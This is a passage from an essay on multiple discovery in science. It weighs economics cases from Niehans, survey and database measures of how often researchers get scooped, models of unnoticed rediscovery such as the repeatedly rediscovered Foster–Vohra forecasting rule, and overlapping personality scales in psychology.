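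European economics was at least divided between 1854 and 1874, with different schools dominant in different countries. Yet Gossen, Jevons and Walras each derived the same equation in that period. It states that people get the most from their money when the last coin spent on each good adds the same satisfaction. Like the Leyden jar, this case shows that a field can duplicate results without agreeing on fundamentals. All three men did know enough calculus to define "the last coin" precisely.

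### The golden rule of growth

The golden rule is another multiple discovery from economics, but its discoverers were all working on an established theory. By 1960 economists had a standard model of growth, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan had published separately in 1956. An obvious question was how much a country should save to get the highest lasting standard of living. A country that saves too little will have few machines, but one that saves too much will spend its output on machines and have little left to consume.

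The answer takes only a few lines. Suppose each worker has capital k and produces f(k), and the workforce grows at rate g. If we ignore wear and tear, the country must invest gk per worker just to equip the newcomers and keep k constant. Consumption per worker is then

c = f(k) − gk,

which is highest where f′(k) = g. In a competitive economy f′(k), the extra output from one more unit of capital, equals the interest rate. The country therefore does best when its interest rate equals its growth rate.

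Niehans lists six publications of this result, by Jacques Desrousseaux and Edmund Phelps in 1961, Maurice Allais, James Meade and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in 1962, and Swan in 1964. They wrote in French, English and German. Niehans thinks anyone working on growth theory then was likely to come across the rule, and that it was published so often because articles and dissertations take time to produce. When the first appeared, the other authors were already working on theirs.

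Kuhn's argument predicts this sort of duplication. The question and the method both came from the model, and it was obvious when two answers agreed. Similar duplication had occurred about five years after John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* (1936), when roughly half a dozen economists found that extra government spending stimulates the economy even if taxes pay for all of it. The first published version was in Danish and went unnoticed abroad. Two others who found the result, William Salant and Paul Samuelson, did not publish it at the time.

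The difference between three discoveries in twenty years and six in about three is weak evidence that a shared model increases duplication. There were far more economists in 1961 than in 1871, which would have led to more duplication even without a shared model. Niehans also selected both cases because they were multiples.

It isn't clear that economics as a whole counts as a field without a paradigm. Niehans observes that it looks to its contemporaries like a chaos of rival methods, ideologies and schools, yet he finds the same discoveries on opposite sides of these divisions. Leonid Kantorovich in Stalin's Soviet Union, and George Dantzig and Tjalling Koopmans in the United States, independently developed linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources. Niehans notes that Kantorovich and Koopmans both had excellent mathematical training and an interest in economic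 planning. He thinks gaps and contradictions in existing theory drive economics forward much more than observations or politics do. If he is right, economic theorists had something like a paradigm even while economists disagreed about much else. His cases would then be weaker evidence than they first appear that fields without a paradigm produce duplicable research.

### Discoveries that nobody repeated

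Niehans also names a few singletons, which he considers remarkably rare. He notes that a discovery may have only one discoverer because news of it spread well, so nobody needed to repeat it, or because it was worthless and never became known, so nobody had a reason to. But if a discovery went unnoticed for a long time, later proved very important and still had no second discoverer, he argues that the world would probably have missed it without its author.

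Niehans's oldest example is Richard Cantillon, who in the first half of the eighteenth century developed a model in which the price of every good depends ultimately on the area of land needed to produce it. Cantillon's book came out in 1755. Niehans believes the model could have saved later economists, including David Ricardo and Karl Marx, from serious mistakes, but they did not understand it and nobody produced it again.

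His other examples are from the twentieth century. In the 1930s Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis, which traces how much each industry needs from every other industry. Niehans thinks that without Leontief, economists would have gone straight to linear programming and never had this planning tool. In 1961 John Muth proposed that economists should assume that the people in a model forecast as well as the model does, an idea now called rational expectations. Economists made little use of it for ten years, until Robert Lucas and others built much of modern macroeconomics on it. The last example is game theory. John von Neumann founded it in a 1928 paper, which attracted little attention until he and Oskar Morgenstern published a book on the subject in 1944.

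These four cases are not equally strong. Muth's ten years of neglect and von Neumann's sixteen are too short to rule out a second discoverer. By the same test, Gossen would have looked like a singleton in 1864, or even in 1870, since Jevons did not publish until 1871. Leontief's work was not neglected for long, so his case depends on the absence of any sign that someone else was about to make the same discovery. Cantillon's is the only case in which other people had generations to repeat the discovery and didn't.

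The game theory example has a more direct problem, because the French mathematician Émile Borel had published several short notes on the subject between 1921 and 1927. Niehans writes that nobody else at the time showed any sign of a similar approach, and that without the 1928 paper there might be no game theory even today. Borel considered games between two players with opposed interests, treated a strategy as a complete method of play, and allowed players to choose among their methods at random with fixed probabilities. He asked whether each player could always find a mixture that protects him as well as possible against any opponent. He showed that players can do this in some games with few methods of play, but for a time he suspected that they can't in general.

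Von Neumann proved that it always works when the number of methods is finite. If A is the table of what the first player wins, and x and y are the two players' mixtures, then

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee himself, and the right side is the least the second player can hold him to. Von Neumann later said that he had worked independently of Borel and had seen nothing worth publishing until he had this theorem.

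The theorem is still a singleton by a strict standard, under which Borel only asked the question, but the two men are co-discoverers by Li and colleagues' looser standard of functional equivalence. In 1934 the statistician Ronald Fisher, apparently unaware of either of them, also used a random mixture of plays to solve an old puzzle about a card game, so at least the basic idea had more than one source. It is much less certain that Borel or Fisher would have produced a general theory, or that economists would have noticed if they had.

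Muth's idea appeared in the same year and discipline as the first two papers on the golden rule. If Niehans is right, the golden rule had six discoverers and Muth's idea had one, so the amount of consensus in the discipline can't explain the difference. A distinction Stigler made in a 1979 letter to Merton, which Diamond quotes, may explain it better. Stigler separated explicit problems, which a field's literature defines at least moderately well, from implicit problems, which are important but unknown to the field's scientists. He thought the crucial question with an implicit problem is whether anyone can state it coherently and solve it, "rather than whether someone else will get there first".

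Brooke recounts in the London Review of Books that Merton cited scientists' concern for priority as support for his view that every singleton is a potential multiple. But scientists compete only over problems they can see, so their concern is good evidence about problems that everyone recognizes and very weak evidence about problems like Muth's, which nobody else seems to have been working on. A field without a paradigm probably has more implicit problems, and this may be a better reason to expect less duplication there than the existence of rival schools. Mature fields have implicit problems too, though, and someone who wants to be hard to replace could look for them there.

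### The objection from hindsight

Some historians deny that the famous multiples in economics were multiples. Textbooks traditionally list Jevons, Walras and Carl Menger of Vienna as discoverers of marginal utility in the 1870s. In 1976 William Jaffé, who had translated Walras into English, argued that the three had much less in common than this grouping suggests. Walras wanted to explain how all the markets in an economy reach equilibrium together, and marginal utility was only one component of his system. Jevons started from Jeremy Bentham's idea that people weigh up pleasures and pains. Menger used no equations and was interested in how people with limited knowledge judge what they need and bargain for it. On this view, later economists picked out the element they found useful in all three and called it the discovery.

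Niehans partly agrees, since he leaves Menger off his list on the ground that he never got as far as Gossen's rule.

In the early 1980s Don Patinkin, an economist who wrote extensively about Keynes, turned this kind of objection into a general test. He held that two scientists have made the same discovery only if it was the "central message" of both, meaning the point each stressed and built his work around rather than a passing remark. Patinkin took the central message of Keynes's *General Theory* to be that changes in total output bring saving and investment back into balance. Admirers of the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and of a group of Swedish economists have credited them with finding Keynes's theory independently. Patinkin concluded that neither Kalecki nor the Swedes had made Keynes's discovery, because Kalecki was mainly concerned with cycles of investment and the Swedes with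 changes in prices.

Patinkin's test helps rule out claims of priority based on a modern-sounding sentence in an old book. It also reduces the number of multiples counted, because two authors have to agree on what is important as well as on what is true. Authors in a field without a paradigm seldom agree on what is important, so few multiples there would pass the test, almost by definition, even if the authors often reached the same conclusions.

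The objection has a good reply, at least where the question is how replaceable someone was. Niehans assesses contributions by what we would lose without them, which he calls Menger's loss principle. Without Gossen, economists would have learned the spending rule from Jevons, and without Jevons, from Walras. This holds whatever each of them regarded as his main point. Jevons and Walras themselves recognized in 1874 that they had arrived at the same theory of exchange, so the match is not purely a product of hindsight. Walras conceded that Jevons had published first.

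But the reply covers only the part of the work that all of them shared. Menger's followers, the Austrian school, built largely on what he wrote about knowledge and the market process, which they could not have found in Walras. So a book's equations can be replaceable even when its way of looking at things is not. Niehans goes much further, suggesting that without Marx or Keynes, economic theory fifty years later would have lost little. That is speculation, and it assumes that what later theorists absorbed from their work is what mattered.

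### Missing failures and missing denominators

According to Niehans, economists have a stock of ready-made theorems and models, which good universities teach. They add those that promise to be useful, keep those that remain useful and forget the rest, however ingenious. He compares this to natural selection and means it as an account of progress. But it is also a reason to distrust any list of historical cases, including his own, because the list can contain only what survived.

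Duplicated work is especially hard to find in the history of fields without a paradigm. We remember the Leyden jar because it led to Franklin's theory, and von Neumann's 1928 paper because game theory became a large field. Most work in an immature field leads to nothing similar. If forty electricians in the 1730s did experiments that led to nothing, and ten of them did the same one, a historian today would probably be unable to tell. Even when a record exists, historians may have good reason to omit it. Kuhn leaves Carl Scheele out of his analysis of the discovery of oxygen because Scheele did not publish until others had repeatedly announced it, so his work did not affect the events that interested Kuhn. But Scheele's work is excellent evidence of how soon someone else would have found oxygen.

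The resulting bias can raise or lower the measured share of multiples. Suppose that in some field, two people independently find each of 100 results, and one person finds each of another 900. The true share of multiples is then 10 percent. Suppose also that each publication has a one-in-ten chance of lasting attention. A result with two discoverers has two chances, so about 19 of the 100 survive, along with 90 of the 900. If historians then track down every forgotten co-discoverer of these 109 results, they will count 19 multiples, or 17 percent. If they don't search at all, they will count only the cases in which both publications survived, which is about one, or less than 1 percent.

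Historians have looked as far back as antiquity for predecessors of Gossen, but few people would look for the co-discoverer of a minor result. Founding discoveries will therefore seem to have more discoverers than ordinary ones, even if researchers pursue both kinds equally often. A field that never settled on a paradigm has no such founding discoveries to prompt a search, so its multiple discoveries are more likely to stay hidden.

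Still, the Leyden jar shows that simultaneous duplication can occur in a field without a paradigm, and the dates give a fair idea of how much later the jar would have been invented without Kleist. In both the Leyden jar and marginal utility cases, duplication had more to do with shared tools than with agreement on theory.

We cannot tell from these cases how often duplication happens. For that we would need a set of results chosen before anyone knew whether they had been found more than once. Niehans set out to collect multiple discoveries, so it is no surprise that he found many. To test Kuhn's idea more fairly, we would take every electrical experiment reported in the ten years before and the ten years after Franklin's theory, and look for matches in both periods with equal care. We would also have to allow for the number of electricians, which the fame of the Leyden jar must have increased.

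## Measured rates of duplication and how they vary with consensus

Surveys and databases, unlike the historical lists, can start with all the researchers or results in a field and count how many had a double. In 1963 Merton proposed using such counts to compare the social sciences with the natural sciences. He wanted evidence about what scientists in different fields do, whereas people usually discussed the unity of science in terms of its logic. Apparently nobody has counted multiples in both groups by the same definition, but several people have done parts of the comparison.

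Simonton (2004), in *Psychology's status as a scientific discipline*, combined seven indicators into a single measure of scientific status, including how much peers agree when they evaluate work and how strongly citations concentrate on a few publications. He then checked the measure against five other indicators, including "anticipation frequency", or how often scientists get scooped. His later article *Varieties of (Scientific) Creativity* lists both anticipation frequency and disciplinary consensus among the factors associated with the ordering of the sciences from "hard" to "soft".

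This is what we would expect if fields with less consensus duplicate less. But there are only a few disciplines to compare, and they differ in many ways. The same ordering also matches how quickly knowledge becomes obsolete and how often lecturers hesitate when they speak, so it doesn't show that consensus itself affects duplication.

*Patterns of scientific research* (Hargens 1975) compares mathematics and chemistry with political science, a choice of fields that suits Merton's purpose. It examines social solidarity within each discipline and how routine its research is. Routine matters to the argument from Kuhn because two people who follow a reliable procedure will probably both get a result, which raises the chance of success in the pair-counting model. The comparison therefore bears on the conditions that should produce duplication, but it doesn't measure how much duplication they produce.

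### How often scientists get scooped

The best-known survey evidence comes from the sociologist Warren Hagstrom. In 1966 he mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of mathematicians, statisticians, physicists, chemists and biologists at American universities with graduate programs, and telephoned those who didn't reply. He got 1,947 responses, a rate of 89 percent, according to Hong and Walsh's *For Money or Glory?* (2008). Hagstrom reported in *Competition in Science* (1974) that more than 60 percent of respondents had lost at least one discovery to someone who published it first, and that about a third were worried it would happen to their current work. Clancy puts the share who had been scooped at 63 percent and adds that 16 percent had been scooped more than once.

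A survey like this can pick up projects that scientists dropped after someone else published, which a count of publications would miss. But it is hard to infer the risk to any one result from a figure for a whole career. Only 1.2 percent of respondents said that someone had already scooped their current research. Clancy assumes that they were halfway through their projects on average, and estimates that a project had about a 2.5 percent chance of being scooped. A scientist who completed 40 projects at that risk would have a 64 percent chance of being scooped at least once.

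This makes career figures a poor way to compare disciplines. In a 1998 survey that Hong and Walsh analyzed, experimental biologists had published an average of 5.2 papers in the previous two years and mathematicians 2.5. At those rates, they would publish 52 and 25 papers in twenty years. If every paper in both fields had the same 2.5 percent risk of being scooped, we would expect 73 percent of the biologists and 47 percent of the mathematicians to have been scooped at least once, even though a typical paper was equally easy to replace in either field. Hagstrom did find that scientists who published a lot were more likely to have been scooped.

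Hagstrom found differences between disciplines and analyzed competition across 35 specialties. Hong and Walsh obtained some of his data by field, but these data cover how worried scientists were about being scooped rather than how often it had happened. In 1966, 68 percent of physicists, 63 percent of experimental biologists and 60 percent of mathematicians were at least slightly concerned that someone else would publish their current research first. The gap between the physicists and the mathematicians is only about twice its standard error, so we shouldn't make much of it. All three fields are also mature sciences, so even a large gap between them would be weak evidence about fields without a paradigm.

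By 1998 the share of experimental biologists who were concerned had risen to 81 percent, compared with 67 percent of physicists and 68 percent of mathematicians. The 1998 sample was small, with only 38 mathematicians answering the question, and about half of the people surveyed responded. Biologists may have come to agree more on problems and methods over those thirty years, as molecular techniques spread. But Hong and Walsh suggest a simpler reason for growing competition in science generally, that the number of researchers grew faster than the number of good positions and prizes. Scientists may also worry more because they have more to lose, even if the risk is the same.

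Competition can also increase duplication by making scientists secretive. In 1966, 55 percent of experimental biologists did not feel safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work, and by 1998 the share had risen to 87 percent. Concern about being scooped was the strongest predictor of secrecy in Hong and Walsh's analysis of the 1998 data. When researchers hide their projects, others find it harder to avoid repeating them. A field could therefore duplicate more work because its members trust each other less, even if they agree as much as before.

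The 1998 survey also covered sociologists, but Hagstrom had no sociologists to compare them with, and Hong and Walsh left the group out of their study. Setting the sociologists' answers beside the physicists' would be an easy first step toward the comparison Merton wanted, although it would still measure worry rather than duplication.

### Counts within single fields

Structural biology has unusually good data on duplication. Researchers submit the three-dimensional protein structures they determine to the Protein Data Bank, usually in confidence until they publish. Clancy reports that the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these submissions to find teams that worked on closely related proteins without seeing each other's results. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discovery. This figure covers almost the whole field, because nearly all protein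 structures go into the archive.

Painter and colleagues studied evolutionary medicine, which applies ideas about evolution to health and disease. They listed the technical terms in the field's articles from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new ones from 2007 on. Of the 3,488 new terms that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6 percent) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. The terms usually came from other disciplines, so when two papers introduced the same one, it suggests that two people separately saw a use for the same borrowed idea.

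Patent records give a much lower figure. Until 2013, the American patent office awarded patents to the first inventor, even if someone else applied first, and it opened a formal dispute when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions in such disputes from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications.

| Study | What counts as duplication | Rate |
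|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | A scientist reports that someone has already published the result of a current project | About 2.5% of projects, by Clancy's estimate |
| Hill and Stein | Teams independently work out closely related proteins | 2.9% of proteins |
| Painter and colleagues | Two or more papers introduce the same term in the same year | At most 5.6% of new terms |
| Ganguli and colleagues | The patent office rules in a dispute over who invented something first | About 0.02% of applications |

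The two middle rows are not a comparison of fields. Read as one, the figures would suggest that the less settled field duplicates about twice as much, the opposite of what the argument from Kuhn implies. Structural biologists share methods, standards and an archive, while evolutionary medicine is a younger field that borrows from several others.

But the two studies measured different things. Two papers that introduce the same word may use it to report different findings, and two papers that make the same point in different words would not match. The 5.6 percent also includes cases in which one author used a new term in two papers in the same year. Physics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* used citation patterns to find pairs of physics papers from the same year that later researchers used in the most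 similar ways. The study's researchers checked 80 highly cited papers from these pairs by hand and judged that 64 were simultaneous discoveries. Of those, 34 were independent, and in the other 30 the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers. If the same proportion held in evolutionary medicine, the 5.6 percent would fall to about 3 percent, close to the figure for proteins. We have no particular reason to think it does, but the apparent difference between the fields is clearly no larger than the uncertainty about what the studies counted.

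Even with identical definitions, a fair comparison would have to account for the size of the fields and include one that really lacks a paradigm. Evolutionary medicine is a doubtful example, because many of its members bring settled methods from biology and medicine.

### Multiples in citation data

Citation data cover far more fields than these studies do. Li and colleagues started with more than 40 million journal articles and selected 12,564 that had at least 100 citations and a disruption index above 0.2. They treated papers that displaced the same most-cited reference as one multiple. Group sizes had the same kind of long tail as in Merton's 264 historical multiples, Simonton's list of 1,434, and 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank.

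A long tail makes fields harder to compare. If a few problems attract a large share of duplicated work, a field's measured rate depends heavily on whether the sample includes one of them. Li and colleagues pool the fields, so their distribution doesn't show whether multiples are more common where consensus is stronger.

To check that a high disruption index means displacement within a single problem, Li and colleagues looked at how often a paper and the reference it displaced belonged to the same field. The two shared a field 62 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for papers paired at random. But the fields are broad categories such as molecular biology, and two papers in the same category can have little to do with each other. One of their examples also shows how hard it is to establish independence. They count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as an independent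 proposal of the double helix, alongside James Watson and Francis Crick's, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray data before they finished their model.

The method can detect at least some work in the social sciences. Surveyed scientists named breakthroughs in sociology, psychology and economics, and several of these have a high disruption index. In sociology, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz's 1998 paper on "small-world" networks displaced Stanley Milgram's 1967 article on how few acquaintances separate two strangers. In economics, John Nash's 1951 paper on games displaced von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. For these examples, however, people looked up the references by hand. The large dataset leaves out books, so an automated search of it could not have found the book that Nash's paper displaced. This omission probably matters most in fields where scholars still publish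 their main ideas in books. The dataset also leaves out conference papers, where most machine learning research is published.

Competing schools can also cause the method to miss duplicates. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) describes displacement as what happens when a new idea does the same job as a "dominant predecessor", but better. In a divided field, each school may have its own dominant predecessor. If members of two schools arrived at the same idea and each displaced their own school's founding text, the method would record two singletons.

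That would make multiples in fields with little consensus look rarer than they are, but the method also misses multiples in close-knit fields. In November 1974 two teams, led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting, announced that they had independently discovered the J/ψ meson. They published in the same issue of *Physical Review Letters* and cited each other. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* calculates that these citations lowered one paper's disruption index from 0.80 to −0.64, far below the cutoff that Li and colleagues used. Fields with shared problems and fast communication are the most likely to have rivals who know each other well enough to exchange citations before publication. The method may therefore undercount multiples in both low-consensus and high-consensus fields, and nobody knows in which the undercount is larger.

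### Whether research frontiers differ in consensus

Any comparison of this kind assumes that some sciences have more consensus than others. The sociologist Stephen Cole questioned this assumption in *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (1983). He distinguished the core of a science, the theories and findings that almost everyone in it accepts, from its research frontier, where people produce new work. The natural sciences may have a more settled core than the social sciences, but Cole found about as much disagreement at the frontier in both. For example, referees of grant proposals disagreed to a similar extent in the natural and social sciences.

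This is a serious problem for the argument from Kuhn, because duplication happens at the frontier rather than on settled questions. If physicists disagree as much as sociologists do about which new projects deserve money, they may also be no more likely than sociologists to choose the same projects.

Two researchers can disagree about whether a proposal is good and still be working on the same problem, because a referee has to judge whether a particular person can carry out a particular plan as well as whether the question matters. The core of a field also affects research at its frontier. The economists who discovered the golden rule took both their question and their method from a growth model they all knew. They could have disagreed about nearly everything else in economics and still have duplicated each other's work. Shared sources of problems and methods therefore matter more for predicting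 duplication than agreement about the merits of the latest papers.

Text analysis comes closer to measuring this. In *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (2016), Evans, Gomez and McFarland used the language of published articles to rate eight disciplines on consensus and on rapid discovery, which Collins thought set the natural sciences apart. They found consistent differences between the hard and social sciences, although some disciplines ranked unexpectedly. Cole may still be right about the frontier, since researchers can disagree while using the same vocabulary.

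Duplication is easier to notice in a field with standard terms, so such a field will have more recorded cases of it. Standard terms will also raise the field's score on text-based measures of consensus. These measures could therefore be correlated with recorded duplication even if consensus had no effect on how often people reach the same result.

Some evidence also suggests that researchers who share a body of accepted knowledge drift toward different topics if they stop reading each other's work. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of how the First World War affected science by cutting the two sides off from each other. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. The researchers compared the titles of scientific papers and found that work on the two sides grew less alike each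 year until the war ended, although scientists on both sides had started with much the same knowledge and methods. The war may also have pushed them toward different topics in other ways, such as through military research. Still, communication seems to help concentrate researchers in a mature field on the same problems, even though it also lets them avoid work that someone else is already doing.

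### Visible importance as a rival explanation

Researchers may duplicate each other because they can all see that certain results would be important, whether or not they agree on much else. The most direct evidence again comes from structural biology. In a second study, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a paper on each protein would receive, using only information available before work started, such as how many earlier papers discussed the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams. In the study's main data, the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

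Differences in consensus can't account for a range that wide, because researchers in one field study all of these proteins with the same methods. A scientist's chance of having a rival could therefore depend much more on which protein she chooses than on whether her field has a paradigm. In the same field, papers on proteins with more than one discoverer averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists whose work received more citations were also more likely to have been scooped, even after he allowed for how many papers they had published. Patents that are more valuable by various measures also block later applications more often, although a blocked applicant may have been adapting a patent he already knew about.

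Clancy concludes that a discovery is likely to have several independent discoverers if people can tell in advance that it will be important, and that this is much less certain for other discoveries. This would explain why lists of famous multiples are so long even though the measured rates are so low. It also suggests that comparisons between disciplines could be misleading if some have more problems that look important beforehand.

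But visible importance and consensus are hard to separate, because agreement on problems and standards helps make importance visible. A structural biologist can guess which proteins her colleagues will cite because she knows what they are working on and what they would accept as a solution. In a field of competing schools, a result that one school considers a breakthrough may seem irrelevant to another, and only members of the first would race to get it. To that extent, visible importance is how a paradigm produces duplication rather than a rival explanation for it.

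A problem's importance can also come from outside its field. A biologist doesn't need a paradigm to see that a protein found in humans may matter to medicine, and electricians in the 1740s didn't need one to see that a bottle that gave a violent shock was worth investigating. We could test the two explanations by taking problems that outsiders considered equally important, some in fields with strong consensus and some in fields with little, and counting how many teams worked on each. If the numbers were similar after allowing for the size of the fields, consensus would have little effect of its own. If far more teams converged in the fields with strong consensus, that would support Kuhn's explanation, which the existing surveys and databases don't.

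## Rediscovery that nobody notices

Surveys of scooping and counts of rival teams mostly measure simultaneous duplication, and provide little evidence about results that someone finds again decades later. For those results, the argument from Kuhn may be backwards. A researcher who suspects that her result is old can check a textbook, if her field has one, or search for the term all her colleagues use. In a field of competing schools, she may not know what the other schools call the idea, or even that they have had it. Such a field could therefore repeat more of its own work than a mature science does, even if it has few recorded multiples.

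### Niehans's model of communication

Niehans regards multiple discoveries as a by-product of poor communication. If everyone who might make a discovery heard of it instantly and at no cost, nobody would make it a second time.

He illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose that two-thirds of discoveries attract notice and one-third don't, and that someone later repeats each of the unnoticed ones. Two-thirds of these repeats attract notice. The rest go unnoticed again and lead to a third discovery, and so on. If u is the chance that a discovery goes unnoticed, the share of results that people discover exactly k times is

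(1 − u) × uᵏ⁻¹.

Niehans starts with 729 results, of which 486 are discovered only once and the other 243 become multiples. He compares the 243 with the list of 264 historical multiples that Merton compiled with Elinor Barber.

| Times discovered | Niehans's model | Merton and Barber's list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 162 | 179 |
| 3 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 18 | 17 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 3 | 11 |

The columns are very close, except in the last row. If the model were right, about two-thirds of discoveries would have attracted notice, and historians using Merton and Barber's criteria should be able to find about 500 singletons. But Niehans warns that the model is primitive, and he doesn't think it describes reality even approximately. He offers it only to illustrate what we might learn about communication from multiples.

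The warning is justified. Every repeat in the model follows a neglected discovery, so the model leaves out simultaneous duplication. A Poisson model can also produce the same proportions if some problems attract more people than others. The match is exact if the average number of discoverers varies between problems according to an exponential distribution with a mean of one half. So we can't tell from the list whether people repeated discoveries because they hadn't heard of them or because many people were trying the same popular problems.

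For a field without a paradigm, the most doubtful assumption is that someone repeats every neglected discovery. If u is the share of discoveries that are neglected and v is the chance that somebody eventually repeats a neglected one, the share of results discovered more than once is u × v. A lack of shared terms and textbooks should raise u. But if researchers scatter over many problems, as the argument from Kuhn implies, v should be lower. Suppose u is 0.1 and v is 0.9 in a mature field, so that 9 percent of its results are multiples. If u is 0.5 in a field without a paradigm, the share is 45 percent if v is also 0.9, but only 5 percent if v is 0.1. Merton and Barber's list doesn't give us u or v for any field.

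Even the 45 percent figure might not appear in the historical record. If historians recognize nine in ten of the mature field's multiples but only one in ten of the other field's, they will record rates of about 8 percent and 4.5 percent. The other field will then appear to have about half as much repetition as the mature field, although it actually has five times as much.

Niehans's remarks on incentives suggest another reason for u to be high without a paradigm. He thinks science needs to reward researchers for publishing discoveries and embarrass them for ignoring what others have already found. Colleagues can't easily embarrass a researcher for missing a work if they don't agree on what she should have read. He expected multiples in economics to become rarer as economists published in English, had more uniform mathematical training and used better databases, although the huge growth in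 publications would work against this.

### Everyday truths

People can also rediscover some things without any theory. Besides the lower value of a second loaf of bread, Niehans mentions the observation that prices rise when there is more money. He thinks this must have been obvious even in the most primitive exchange, and that people have "discovered" it countless times. Another example is the argument that spending on public works creates further demand, because the people who receive the money spend it again. Niehans suspects that people already said this about the Egyptian pyramids. Saint-Simon's followers used the argument for the Paris boulevards, long before Keynes and his colleague Richard Kahn gave it a mathematical form.

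For truths like these, v is close to 1 in any field, so a field's measured rate of duplication depends heavily on whether we count them as results.

Unnoticed rediscovery also happens in mature fields. Niehans says that a modern economist with a small problem does best to solve it herself instead of looking up the answer, and that the solution is usually not worth publishing. Many economists must have worked out the same minor results. Good shared tools make this repetition more common because they make it quicker to work out an answer than to find it in the literature.

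### A result found at least 16 times

The best-documented case of unnoticed rediscovery comes from mathematics. *A Randomization Rule for Selecting Forecasts* (Foster and Vohra, 1993) proposed a way of choosing among forecasts that requires no assumptions about how the predicted events behave. *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers The Discovered* (Kolata, 2006), a New York Times article, reports that Foster and Vohra later learned that others had made the same discovery at least 16 times since the 1950s. According to Vohra, none of them had realized that their work was not original.

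The result is easiest to explain with a forecaster who predicts each morning whether a stock will go up or down that day, after hearing the predictions of ten experts. The price may move in any way at all, even as if someone were trying to fool her. Yet in the long run she can be wrong hardly more often than the expert who turns out to have been the best. This seems impossible, because nobody knows who the best expert is until the end, and she can't rely on the majority, since most of the experts may be wrong every day.

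Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, describe one way to do it. Each expert starts with a weight of 1. Every morning the forecaster picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to the weights, and follows that expert's prediction. Once the price has moved, she multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by 1 − η, where η is a small number such as 0.1. Experts who are often wrong soon have so little weight that she almost never picks them. If there are n experts and the best of them makes m mistakes, her expected number of mistakes is at most

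(1 + η)m + (ln n)/η.

Suppose the best of ten experts is wrong on 400 of 1,000 days. With η at 0.1, the forecaster can expect at most 463 mistakes. If the best expert is wrong on 40,000 of 100,000 days and η is 0.01, she can expect at most 40,630. Her expected regret, meaning her mistakes in excess of the best expert's, is at most 6.3 percent of days in the first case and 0.63 percent in the second. This limit keeps falling over longer periods if she chooses η well.

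Each discoverer gave the result a different name and description. The statistician David Blackwell wrote about controlled random walks, and later papers had titles such as "On Pseudo Games", "Universal Coding" and "Universal Portfolios". Search engines look for words instead of ideas, and Vohra told Kolata, "It's not obvious how you do a literature search for this result." Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, trace the problem through statistics, information theory, game theory, machine learning and mathematical finance. Researchers in these fields discovered some of the main principles independently, and their different vocabularies made it hard to communicate. It was clear only by the mid-1990s how much they could teach each other.

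This is strong evidence that separate vocabularies can hide repetition for decades. It is weaker evidence about fields without a paradigm, because the people involved all agreed on what counts as a proof. They lacked a common language with neighboring fields, which a mature science can also lack.

The number 16 also depends on how strictly we define the result. James Hannan developed a forecasting method in the 1950s that Arora and colleagues describe as different from theirs but related. They show that, with the right settings, Hannan's method produces the same rule for updating the weights. Sociologists with rival theories have no such proofs, so we may know about this case only because it happened in mathematics.

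Shared terms don't prevent repetition either. Kolata describes 64 clinical trials that tested whether patients who received the drug aprotinin during surgery needed fewer transfusions. Every trial found that they did, and anyone could have found the earlier trials by searching a medical database for the drug's name. But Gregory Nuttall of the Mayo Clinic, who had studied the drug, said that he had read the literature and suspected that others had too. He added that the results did not always make the benefit obvious. Many of the trials may therefore have been deliberate replications. The trials were much easier to count than the versions of Foster and Vohra's theorem because they all used the same name for the drug.

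### Overlapping measures in psychology

Psychologists often measure a trait with a scale, a set of statements that people rate by how well each one describes them. Someone who agrees with "I finish whatever I begin" might score highly for grit on one scale and for conscientiousness on another. Psychologists call it a jangle fallacy when people mistake one thing for two because it has two names. The opposite mistake, the jingle fallacy, is to assume that two scales measure the same thing because they share a name.

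Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs (the traits, states and abilities that psychologists try to measure) and 43,000 measures in the American Psychological Association's database of tests. Psychologists have used most measures only once or twice, according to Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes*. They think this is partly because reusable measures are hard to find in such a fragmented literature. They also blame researchers for promoting their own brands, and a researcher who does that may already know of a similar scale. Elson and colleagues first reported that the fragmentation was getting worse, but after correcting an error in their calculations, they concluded in *Author Correction* (2024) that it had stayed fairly constant.

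In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) looked for overlap directly by using a language model to compare the statements in personality scales with the scales' labels. They used a public collection of 4,452 statements, grouped into 459 scales with 277 different labels. The model turned each statement into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Wulff and Mata averaged the embeddings of the statements in each scale and made separate embeddings for the labels. As a check, they used the embeddings to predict how strongly people's scores on different scales would correlate. For statements not used to train the model, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.63 with the actual values.

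Wulff and Mata found 164 pairs of scales with similar content but dissimilar labels, a sign of a possible jangle fallacy. These are only about 0.16 percent of the 105,111 possible pairs, but their scales represent 80 different constructs. Another 340 pairs had similar labels but dissimilar content. When Wulff and Mata used a computer to regroup the scales by content, they could reduce the number of labels by 75 percent and mismatches by 58 percent.

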